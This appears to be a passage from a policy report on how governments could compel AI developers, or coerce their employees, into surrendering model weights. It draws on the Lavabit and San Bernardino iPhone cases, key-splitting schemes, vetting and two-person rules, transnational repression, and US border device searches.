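In June 2013 the US government obtained a court order for metadata on one user of the email service Lavabit, such as the senders, recipients and times of emails. According to *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, eventually let the FBI attach a monitoring device, but it could not read the encrypted traffic. Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or earlier if his schedule allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check his work.

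On 1 August the court ordered Levison to surrender the keys. He gave the FBI an 11-page printout of them in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The court then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later he handed over the keys and closed the service. By then the government had lost six weeks of data.

Lavabit used just five pairs of keys for all its customers, so an order about one person's metadata gave the government the technical means, but not the permission, to read everyone's traffic. A developer that encrypts its weights and keeps the key is in much the same position, because an order can demand the key instead of the file.

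The Lavabit case is weaker as a legal precedent. The appeals court upheld the penalties because the company had not made its main arguments in the lower court. It never decided whether the metadata law extends to encryption keys.

### The iPhone that Apple could have opened

After an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode by disabling the erasure, letting the FBI enter passcodes electronically and removing the delays between guesses. It suggested that Apple do this by writing software that would run only on this phone.

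Apple had no such software but could write it. iPhones run only software that carries Apple's digital signature, and Apple controlled both the source code and the signing key. It estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Its lawyers objected that the government wanted to force companies to "undermine the basic security and privacy interests" of hundreds of millions of people, according to Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016).

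In the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California blamed Apple's "deliberate marketing decision" to build phones that the government could not search. The prosecutors pointed out that courts had already made telephone companies reprogram their computers to trace calls. In a footnote citing the Lavabit ruling, they suggested that Apple could do less work by handing over its source code and signing key and letting the FBI modify the software itself. They had not requested the code or the key, which they called "the keys to the kingdom" elsewhere in the filing.

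The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their powers. On 29 February 2016 a magistrate judge in New York held that the Act did not authorise similar compelled help with another iPhone, and the government appealed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*). The California court never settled the question. On 28 March the government announced that it had got into the phone in that case without Apple's help (US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, *Government's Status Report*, 2016), and the court ended the case the next day (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016).

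An outside vendor found a way into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) concluded that the FBI had been truthful when it said it could not open the phone. However, the head of one FBI unit knew that a vendor was almost 90% of the way to a method, and he had only just begun contacting vendors when prosecutors went to court. A state that cannot get something from a company may still get it by hacking, so being unable to comply helps a developer only if its technical defences can also stop that state's hackers.

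### When inability weakens a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) why someone might want to be unable to comply. He mentions trucks with the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." A robber who reads it has little reason to threaten the driver. Time locks on bank vaults work the same way. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted.

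A sign saying that a driver cannot hand over the cargo protects him only if the robber reads it before making a threat. Schelling warns that if a threatened person's inability or stubbornness fails to persuade the other side, and the other side commits itself to the threat, both lose: the driver gets hurt and the robber still has no cargo. A developer would therefore need to publish its design and let outsiders verify it before any state makes a demand. Signal's years of published replies to legal demands may serve this purpose, since the next prosecutor can read them and know what to expect.

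A developer also gains little if someone else can restore its ability to comply. In one of Schelling's examples, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than a certain price. The bet strengthens his position until the seller finds the third party and pays him to cancel it. Similarly, if a developer gives its only key to a foreign trustee, a state can pressure the trustee instead.

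Unlike a roadside robber, a government can demand that a company redesign its security, and can wait while it does so. The FBI wanted Apple to create new software, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption in Britain after a secret notice. A government might also punish a company that cannot comply, to discourage others from copying its design. Schelling's argument is strongest when the coercer needs results quickly and can't force a redesign.

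### Why model weights are harder to protect than messages

Unlike Signal, which can deliver a message without reading it, a developer needs the weights in usable form to run a model, because the chips multiply by the actual numbers. Some encryption methods allow arithmetic on encrypted data, but they add so much computation that developers do not use them to run their largest models.

Users and most employees don't need to see the weights. RAND observes that most uses do not require flexible access to the full file, so a developer can make people work through interfaces that resist copying. But someone has to maintain the interface software. Whoever controls that software can usually change it to save a copy, and a state can order them to do so.

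Five controls could make this harder. Each can stop some attackers, but a developer under orders may have ways around it.

**Confidential computing** uses special hardware to keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor, so the machine's administrators cannot read it. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running, a process called attestation. The developer can set its key server to release the decryption key only to software it has approved. Nvidia has offered it on AI accelerators, the chips that run large models, since its H100 generation.

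This protection helps most when a state serves its order on a cloud provider. If it holds, the provider can hand over only encrypted data, and the state has to approach the developer. It helps less against an order to the developer, which can write a new version of its software that exports the weights, approve that version and release the key to it. The attestation would still correctly identify the software the developer had approved.

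A developer could let outside parties veto new versions, or publish a record of every version it approves. A public record would make a secret order harder to hide if outsiders could tell what each version did, but it would not prevent the weights from being copied. Either way, the developer would still depend on the chip maker, which might receive its own order, and on the hardware withstanding an attack by someone who physically holds it.

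Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. A developer with such a module could truthfully tell a court that it cannot export its key. But the state would not need the key, because the developer could use the module to decrypt the weights and hand them over. Similarly, the order against Apple would have made the company sign one piece of software but let it keep the signing key.

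A device on a data centre's only outgoing connection can limit the rate at which data leaves. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and each server may send out 10 kilobytes a second, enough for about 2,500 tokens of text. One server would need 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to send out the weights. But 1,000 servers that each sent a different part would finish in about 28 hours, so the limit has to apply to the whole site.

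A compelled developer could raise the limit on outbound data, replace the device that enforces it, or carry the weights out on a disk. A limit fixed in hardware would at least require physical work, which takes longer and involves more people than changing a setting. That could give lawyers time to reach a judge.

Management under orders could get around multiparty authorization by replacing approvers who refuse or reducing the number needed. A state could also threaten the approvers themselves. To guard against this, a developer could choose approvers at random, so that nobody would know in advance whom to threaten. Schelling noted that rotating watchmen or assigning them in random pairs protects them from threats as well as bribes.

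If a developer encrypts its weights and keeps no spare key, losing the key means losing the weights. But as long as the developer can use the key to start the model, it can also use it to copy the weights for the state.

The developer can make itself unable to comply only by destroying the key, which makes sense for a retired model but would mean losing a current one. If the developer destroys the key after an order arrives, a court may treat this as contempt or obstruction.

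These controls work better when the developer cannot change them without someone outside its control.

### Splitting a key between three states

A company can involve outsiders by dividing the decryption key among several people. In Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, the key is a number hidden in a formula. Suppose the key is 5 and the formula is 5 + 2*x* + *x*². Setting *x* to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives the five shares 8, 13, 20, 29 and 40.

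Any three shares reveal the formula. The first three rise by 5 and then by 7, so the previous step must have been 3, and the key is 8 − 3 = 5. Two shares are not enough, because for every possible key there is a formula of the same type that fits both. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares give no information about the key.

Suppose holders in state X have two shares of a key, holders in state Y have two and a holder in state Z has one. Each state can compel everyone on its territory. If there are *n* shares and *k* are needed to use the key, a group that controls *s* shares can obtain the key if *s* ≥ *k*. It can block the key's use if the others have too few shares, which happens when *n* − *s* < *k*.

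Here *n* is 5 and *k* is 3. X controls two shares, so it cannot obtain the key alone. It can't block the key either, because the other three shares are enough without it. Y also controls two shares and Z controls one, so neither of them can obtain or block the key alone. But any two states control at least three shares between them, so together they can obtain the key or prevent anyone else from using it.

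Changing the number of shares needed changes who has power over the key:

| Shares needed | States that can obtain the key alone | Pairs that can obtain it | States that can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X, Y | All | None |
| 3 | None | All | None |
| 4 | None | X and Y | X, Y |
| 5 | None | None | X, Y, Z |

Requiring all five shares protects best against theft, but any one of the three states could then shut the developer out of its own model. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise if the states are unlikely to cooperate, but a poor one if X and Y have a treaty under which each enforces the other's demands.

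The arithmetic assumes that the holders act independently. If they all work for subsidiaries of one parent company, the parent's home state can order the parent to instruct all five, wherever they live. Keeping the shares in different places then gives little protection against that state. The developer could instead use independent holders, such as law firms or foundations, and give them the right to refuse. But it would then depend on them to keep its business running, and a state could still try to persuade or pressure them directly.

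Splitting the key also does not protect weights that are already decrypted. Suppose the model runs in a data centre in Z, the state with a single share, and the holders have approved the use of the key. The servers' memory then contains the weights in usable form, and Z can order the operators to copy them without needing anyone's share. The scheme protects stored copies, including backups and models not in use, but the security of a running model depends on where it runs.

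A home state could also order the developer to abandon the scheme. The developer might then load the model normally, save a copy and encrypt it with an ordinary key. To prevent this, the key holders would need to control changes to the software as well as the key, for example through the attestation checks in confidential computing. They could then refuse to release the key to a version that exports weights. This combination comes closer to making the developer unable to comply than any single control does, but it depends on the holders understanding the software they approve.

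### Access for legal compliance and emergencies

Many organisations deliberately keep another way into their encrypted data in case they need to answer a court order, or recover files after someone loses a key or a disaster destroys the main system. An emergency key has to work when the usual people or systems are unavailable, so a thief or coerced employee who gets it may be able to bypass the usual approvals and other defences.

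Apple feared that criminals and foreign agents would get hold of the software the FBI wanted. Prosecutors replied that the software would contain the phone's unique identifier, and that changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. A thief could therefore use it only on that phone. This is a strong reply for a single tool that Apple would keep, but it does not apply to model weights, because a stolen copy runs on any suitable computers without a signature from the developer.

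Apple also said that helping the FBI would leave it no choice but to help repressive states. The US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California answered that such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad, which the order would not change. It added that, by Apple's own figures, China had asked for information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and Apple had produced data 74% of the time.

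The prosecutors were right that an American order would not give China new legal powers. But once a company has built a tool for one government, it can no longer tell another government that the tool does not exist. If a developer set up a way to copy weights for its home state, a host state would know to ask for copies made the same way.

A developer can prepare for many emergencies without giving anyone the power to copy the weights. An emergency control could stop the model or cut its network connection, and someone who misused it could interrupt the service but not obtain the weights. Recovering lost weights, however, requires a usable key. Since recovery should be rare, a developer could split the recovery key among more people, require more of them to agree than for daily use, and accept a delay of several days.

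Governments might not let a developer give up the ability to copy its weights. In Britain, a technical capability notice might forbid it, if such notices can apply to model weights. In the United States, the Apple case left open whether a court can make a company write software to defeat its own protections. An American developer that designed its systems to resist orders would therefore not know whether a court could make it redesign them.

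## Threats and pressure on employees and their relatives

A state with no legal power over a developer may still be able to threaten an engineer whose parents live in that state. If the developer has an office there, the police can arrest its staff.

### How a coerced employee differs from a bribed one

Most insiders in the well-known spy cases wanted money or believed in a cause. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who claimed he spied purely for money, and Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed American policy in Central America. Such people may show warning signs, such as unexplained income or open resentment. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft SL5 standard, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" often precede some types of insider crime.

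A coerced employee may show none of the usual warning signs. They may like their job, have no debts, and have answered every question truthfully during vetting, because the threat came years later. They also have strong reasons to keep quiet. Whoever is threatening them will probably say that a relative will suffer if they tell anyone, and they may also expect to lose their job.

However, coercion can reveal which state is behind it. RAND points out that recruiters can pretend to be anyone and invent a purpose that suits the target. For example, they could tell an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. A state would find it much harder to hide its identity when threatening to keep the engineer's father in prison, because only the government holding him can release him. The engineer then knows which state is responsible and can report it. The staged offences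 that RAND describes avoid this problem, because recruiters can use any false identity when they threaten to expose the target.

### What a state can threaten

The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* uses the term "coercion by proxy" for threats to relatives or associates who remain in the target's country of origin. It also describes how a government can control someone's movement by revoking their passport or refusing them consular services, which may leave them unable to travel or get them detained. Some observers worry that governments also misuse anti-money-laundering tools to cut people off from banks.

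Many of these measures look like ordinary administrative decisions. A government can dismiss an engineer's brother from a state job, or keep the engineer's mother in the country by declining to renew her passport. Neither act requires an explicit threat, so the engineer may have little evidence to give the police.

A state can also pursue someone abroad by prosecuting them and asking Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a "Red Notice", an alert for a wanted person. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports that 45 Interpol staff review an average of more than 10,000 such notices a year. According to a media investigation it cites, Interpol approved 90% of Russia's requests even after adding extra checks on them. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aysoltan Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her on the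 same notice in 2025. An engineer who travels to conferences could be detained in the same way, and the state could offer to withdraw the notice in exchange for help.

Attackers can get into an encrypted device without hacking it by using violence to make its owner reveal the password. In January 2025 armed men in Nairobi abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, assaulted her and tried to get into her phone. Her political movement blamed Tanzanian security agents.

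States may also have more material for blackmail than they used to. INSA, an American intelligence and national security association, warns in *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) that China has collected personal, financial and medical data from government and commercial databases, which helps it choose people to target. Lohn's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), adds that some people now keep searchable archives of their conversations for AI assistants to use, and that these can include things they would previously have told only a therapist or a spouse. Lohn describes this as a new opportunity for coercion but gives no example of a state using it.

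### Threats in Ukraine and Moscow

RAND cites an unproven accusation that Russia coerced Ukrainian intelligence officers by threatening their families. Few AI engineers are in a position like that of officers in a country at war. But if the accusation is true, the threats worked on people whom an intelligence service had presumably vetted.

Russia's pressure on Google and Apple in 2021 is closer to what an AI developer might face. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had produced an app to organise protest votes in that September's parliamentary elections. Agents went to a Google executive's Moscow home and demanded the app's removal, according to Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. An Apple representative in the city received similar threats. A person close to Google told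 reporters that officials had threatened to imprison the company's local employees (Fortune, 2021). Both companies removed the app from their Russian stores as voting began.

These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other and with what the companies did. They also fit a wider campaign in which the government fined technology firms a total of $120 million and ordered 13 of the largest to keep employees in the country, where it could arrest them, according to the Washington Post article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia*.

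The Russian agents were using employees as hostages to change a decision by the company, so it hardly mattered what the employees themselves could do. A state that wanted model weights could similarly threaten a sales manager who had never had access to them, to pressure headquarters into getting them from someone who did.

However, removing an app from one country's store is a small concession that a company can reverse after the election. Surrendering weights would be irreversible and would harm a developer far more. A developer might therefore refuse, but its employees could then go to prison.

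### How many governments pursue people abroad

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, writing for the American human rights organisation Freedom House, compile the most systematic count of direct, physical action by governments against critics abroad. They recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up more than three quarters of the 2025 incidents. At least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad, including six that Freedom House identified for the first time in 2025.

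The 126 incidents come from the media, civil society groups, international organisations and other public reports, and probably represent only a small fraction of the real number, according to *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (Plaut, 2026). The count also leaves out threats to relatives, such as an engineer's parents, which are the kind of pressure that matters most for a coerced insider. In NewEurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*, Gorokhovskaia describes "a whole universe of digital or indirect transnational repression" beyond the physical cases, and the article notes that threats to friends and family are harder to track and validate.

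The figures are evidence that many governments are able and willing to threaten people outside their borders, but they don't measure the danger to AI staff, because the people in the database are mostly activists, journalists, politicians and members of persecuted minorities. A government may take greater risks to silence a critic than to steal technology, or the reverse.

Some governments also help each other target people abroad. More than half of the incidents in 2025 took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where the authorities in several countries cooperated. Thailand returned 40 Uyghur men to China, and its deputy foreign minister said that this helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". Kenya's foreign minister admitted that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize an opposition politician in Nairobi. An employee who stays away from the state threatening them may therefore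 still be at risk in a country that cooperates with it. Europe had 14 of the incidents and the Americas 10, so staff in the places where most leading developers work seem less exposed to physical action, but the same may not be true of their relatives elsewhere.

### Why court cases mostly show theft for gain

The best-known prosecution over AI secrets involved no reported coercion. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI technology secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) notes that, according to the indictment, the thefts began shortly after a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer.

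Other industries have similar cases. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, describes how Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed secret formulas for can coatings on her screen to get around security measures. She expected a job and a share of a new business in China. A jury convicted her in 2021. Yu Long, who took documents about American fighter jet engines, had applied to a Chinese talent programme and wanted to "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". INSA says most people who steal research from American universities do it to advance their careers in China.

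Coercion may still be more common than these cases suggest, because it can leave less evidence. Investigators can trace employees who steal for personal gain through payments, job applications and new companies, but a coerced employee may gain nothing and tell no one. Prosecutors who learn of the threats may prefer to use the employee as a witness, in which case no trial makes the coercion public.

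Known cases will understate the share of thefts committed under threat if coerced employees are caught less often than those who steal for gain. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees who steal secrets, 80 do so for gain and 20 under threat. If investigators catch 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will find 32 employees who stole for gain and two who were coerced. Coercion will then account for 2 of 34 known cases, or about 6%, although its true share is 20%. Known cases could also overstate coercion, since a defendant who stole for money has a good reason to claim that someone threatened their family.

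Warnings from officials and researchers are weaker evidence than any of these cases. Axios reported in 2024 that AI companies had to watch for employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying, but its only example was Ding. Lohn told the commission that China had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to move there, and cited Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to make people return from abroad, as the means of coercion. He did not name any researcher the campaign had targeted. Even if it did target some, getting a researcher to move to China is different from getting one in California to copy a file, though the same threat could be used for both.

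### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose the most detailed public rules for vetting AI staff. Their draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. The last column of this table is an assessment of how the measures would work on someone acting under threat.

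| Level | Main requirements | Likely effect on a coerced employee |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, criminal record checks, confidentiality agreement, account audits | Little, as the person has a clean record |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Some, if the employee reports the contact |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel | Some, as the company can warn against a risky trip |
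| SenL-5, for people who look after the weights | Intensive monitoring, special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving | More, as monitoring may catch unusual copying |

Vetting can help a company plan for threats, for example by revealing that an applicant's parents live under a government that wants the weights. But vetting mostly tests honesty and reliability, and an honest, reliable employee can still be coerced. Under the draft, companies would rescreen SenL-5 staff every 13 months, while a state could threaten someone and get what it wants within a week.

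The forms also create a risk. Thiergart and colleagues want staff at every level to complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances, which asks about relatives, foreign contacts and money problems. RAND reports that hackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management and compromise tens of millions of these government records. A developer that collects similar files will hold a list of the people its staff care about most, and should protect it almost as carefully as the weights.

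Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help. That help could matter here, since an intelligence agency might know that a foreign service had detained an engineer's father, which a company could hardly discover by itself. Their draft's open questions include how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices, and whether state laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they have in mind.

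### Limiting what one person can hand over

A company doesn't have to identify the coerced employee if no single employee can export the weights. The SL5 draft requires two people for operations on the weights, at least one of them at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Nobody can write and run new code next to the weights, because all code there must first pass testing and be cryptographically signed.

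The benefit can be large. Suppose that 20 people can take part in copying the weights, the most that RAND suggests for SL3, and that a particular state has a 5% chance of being able to coerce any one of them. If one person can copy the weights alone, the probability that the state can coerce at least one suitable person is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If two people have to act together, the state also fails when it can coerce exactly one. The probability of that is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, which lowers the state's chance of success to 26%. The table gives the results for other arrangements, again with invented figures.

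| People who can take part | Chance of coercing each | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 2% | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that each person's exposure is independent of the others'. The state's task would be easier if two colleagues came from the same city or were married to each other. A coerced employee may also deceive the second approver, for instance by presenting the copy as a routine backup. The second approver therefore has to understand the request and be free to refuse it.

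These rules do not protect copies of the weights kept outside the systems they govern. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though this will probably become rarer. To obtain such a copy, a state would need to coerce only the laptop's owner. Limits on export also work less well for research know-how. RAND's follow-up report on know-how contrasts weights, which a company can centralise, with insights, which are spread among its employees. A coerced researcher who cannot deliver the weights may still be able to explain how to train a similar model.

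A two-person rule would not have helped Google in Moscow either, because the agents wanted a decision from management. The most reliable defence is to have no staff in the state making the threats, which is presumably why Russia ordered technology firms to keep staff in the country.

### Reporting a threat, and help for families

The best time to stop a coerced employee is before they copy the weights, but they may be the only person at the company who knows about the threat. Whether they report it depends largely on what they expect to happen if they do.

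Under the SL5 draft, the company can suspend an employee's access if it sees signs of risk. This is sensible when an employee has been threatened, since the threat may continue after they report it. Suspension also helps the employee, who can then truthfully tell whoever is threatening them that they no longer have access. If Schelling's argument holds, a threat is less useful against someone who cannot comply. But if colleagues see suspension as the first step towards dismissal, few will report a threat and risk being suspended.

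The risk is greater for an employee on a work visa, who may have to leave the United States after losing their job and could end up back in the country that made the threat. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan report that American authorities detained several exiled activists in 2025 and deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, whom Russia promptly arrested.

A developer could promise in advance that anyone who reports a threat will keep their pay, position and immigration support while their access is suspended. The promise should cover only people who report before they copy anything. Otherwise, an employee who had sold the weights could later falsely claim to have been threatened.

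Protecting relatives is harder. French police moved the Russian founder of a prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest the suspects in a possible assassination plot. A member of parliament says Belgian police warned her that Iran might try to kidnap her. Such protection usually goes to very few people. Roshaan Khattak, a Pakistani human rights defender studying at Cambridge, has struggled to get either the university or the police to help with threats, even though Britain has trained officers to deal with this problem.

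All these people were in a country whose police might protect them, but no foreign police force can guard an engineer's parents in the state that is threatening them. A developer could offer to pay for close relatives to move before any threat arises, but that state may refuse them passports, and many parents do not want to emigrate. The developer's home state can penalize the officials responsible, as the United States did when it restricted visas for Thai officials over the return of the Uyghurs. Such penalties may discourage later threats but do little for a relative already in prison.

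### Screening by nationality or family ties

Relatives abroad are hard to protect, so some people would rather keep employees who have them away from the weights. Citing The Information, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. But later that month, a Commerce Department licence requirement cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two models until the department lifted it.

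There is a serious security argument for a narrow version of this policy. A developer may need only a few dozen people who can export the weights, and it could fill those posts with people whom hostile states have no obvious way to pressure. Everyone else could keep their jobs. This would also spare some employees from threats, because a state gains less from threatening someone without access.

However, nationality is a poor guide to who has family or property within a hostile state's reach, and screening by nationality would affect many researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In another study, 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

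Excluding such people could strengthen the state that the policy is meant to guard against. China actively recruits AI researchers, and Lohn told the commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped it. He recommended making the United States more welcoming. A cautionary example is the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018 and ended in 2022 after critics argued that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

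Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also restricts employers in the United States, because it generally prohibits discrimination by national origin. Export law gives them a reason to consider nationality, since showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Just Security notes that the rules for defence exports do not treat nationality alone as a bar to access. In certain cases, those rules let a company screen staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' nationals. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt this approach, with the most thorough checks for the few people who could move raw weights.

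Screening employees by their foreign contacts comes closer to identifying what a state could use against them than screening by passport does, but it was designed to find people who might divert technology, so it misses some people who could be coerced. It would flag an employee who phones their mother abroad every week but not one who has not spoken to their mother for ten years and might still give in if the police arrested her. If employees learn that family contact can lose them access, some will hide it, and the company will then know less about who is vulnerable.

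California law makes it harder to check job applicants for foreign influence. When a company hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, it generally has to disclose the nature of the inquiry, and the applicant has a right to request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent such checks, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. But secrecy harms applicants who are at risk of coercion, because they most need to know that a foreign state might target them.

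Limiting what any one person can deliver avoids much of this dispute. In the invented example, screening that halved each person's exposure would cut the state's chance of finding someone to coerce from 64% to 40%. Requiring two people to export the weights would cut it to 26% without excluding anyone. Doing both would cut it to 9%, so a developer that already has a two-person rule could still gain from screening its few weight custodians. The case for screening thousands of other employees in the same way is much weaker, because none of them could export the weights even under threat.

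## What a state can take on its own territory: border searches and data centre seizures

A two-person rule protects weights that stay inside a developer's own systems. But engineers take work laptops to conferences abroad, and developers load models onto servers in other countries. Local officers may be able to search the laptops or seize the servers, regardless of the developer's rules.

### What American border officers may search

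Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search someone's phone, but the border is an exception. Officers of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can search the devices of anyone entering or leaving the country, including citizens. CBP's current rules, *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), cover phones, laptops and portable drives.

In a basic search, an officer looks through what is on the device and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents. This requires a senior official's approval and either a national security concern or reasonable suspicion that someone has broken a law CBP enforces. Connecting equipment only to get past a password or encryption does not make a search advanced, so an officer may get into a locked laptop this way without suspicion.

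CBP's stated reasons for searching devices include the theft of proprietary information and breaches of export controls, so a developer's code is well within the scope of a search. Officers can read business information but must keep it confidential. They must also disconnect the device from networks, and may not deliberately use it to open files stored only elsewhere. This limit is the most important one for an AI developer, because the weights are normally on a server and the laptop is only a way to reach them. The limit binds only CBP, so if CBP passes the device to Homeland Security Investigations, an investigative agency in the same department, that agency's own policy applies.

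### How often officers search devices, and what the courts allow

CBP searched 55,318 devices in the year to September 2025, while processing more than 419 million travellers, according to Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a law firm's guide for Chinese companies. That is about one search for every 7,600 travellers. Roughly three quarters of the searches involved people who were not US citizens. *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* (2026) reports 47,517 basic and 4,564 advanced searches in the nine months to June 2026, a total 32% higher than in the same period a year earlier.

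At the 2025 rate, a developer whose staff crossed the border 1,000 times in a year would have about a 12% chance of at least one search:

1 − (1 − 1/7,600)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.12

But officers target some travellers deliberately. *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (Hou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how customs agents at Dallas-Fort Worth airport seized laptops from employees of Huawei, which was already under investigation. Other American investigators can ask CBP to search a traveller for them, according to an article summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. An engineer whom a government has singled out faces a much higher risk than the average traveller.

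Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question let officers look through a phone by hand without any suspicion. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the same view in September 2026 in *United States v. Alisigwe*, which concerned a man whose phone officers had scrolled through and photographed at an airport. One of the three judges agreed that he should lose but rejected the broad rule. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also allows manual searches without suspicion but requires some connection to contraband.

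The courts disagree more about forensic searches, in which officers copy and analyse a device's contents. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits require reasonable suspicion for a forensic search and the Eleventh does not, according to *美國邊境電子裝置搜查的件數與出國前的判斷* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to border device searches. Officers have searched the phone of George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer, at least five times, and in August 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to require a warrant. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) calls the appeals courts "intractably divided". The Supreme Court's docket shows that the government waived its right to respond. In late October a newspaper columnist was still urging the court to take the case.

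A victory for Anibowei would help AI developers less than it might seem, because courts often enforce the warrant rule by keeping evidence out of a trial. That can help a criminal defendant, but it doesn't help a company whose trade secrets an officer has already read.

### The price of refusing to unlock a device

Travellers to the United States must present their devices in a condition that lets officers inspect them. If a traveller refuses to unlock a device, Customs and Border Protection can keep it, usually for up to five days and for longer with a senior official's approval. The agency can't refuse entry to a US citizen for this reason alone, but a foreign visitor risks being turned away. An engineer on a work visa therefore has far more to lose by refusing than a colleague who is a US citizen.

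The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, gives travellers some help. Hou and colleagues report that most courts that have considered the question treat revealing a passcode as protected testimony, but that courts are less likely to protect a fingerprint or face scan. They advise travellers to switch off fingerprint and face unlocking before reaching the border. However, one appeals court let prosecutors use evidence from a man's phone even while agreeing that agents had violated his rights by making him write down his password.

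Destroying the data is much riskier than refusing to unlock it. In January 2025 Samuel Turnick, a US citizen, gave officers at Atlanta airport a password that erased his phone. Prosecutors charged him with destroying property to prevent its seizure, a crime that requires no link to an existing investigation. Turnick argues that the seizure was unlawful and that officers targeted him for his political activism. The prosecution is a warning to companies that give staff distress passwords, which are entered under pressure to trigger a protective response. Such a password could silently alert the employer without destroying data. Software that shows different files depending on the password also leaves the data intact, but the law firm Steptoe cautions that officers may treat it as obstruction.

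Britain goes further and makes refusal a crime. Under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, officers at ports and airports can stop and search travellers without suspicion to find out whether they are involved in terrorism, and anyone who deliberately withholds a password can go to prison. A 2019 law added a similar power to examine people who may be acting for hostile states, which is closer to the situation an AI engineer might face.

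In mainland China, officers have less need for a special border power because their powers under the National Intelligence Law apply anywhere in the country. They can use the same powers on an engineer at a hotel as at the airport.

### An engineer's phone and a minister's laptop

RAND illustrates the risk to travellers with two cases. In one, American border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he returned from a trip to Chile. They pressured him into letting them search his phone, even though it belonged to NASA, which is also part of the US government.

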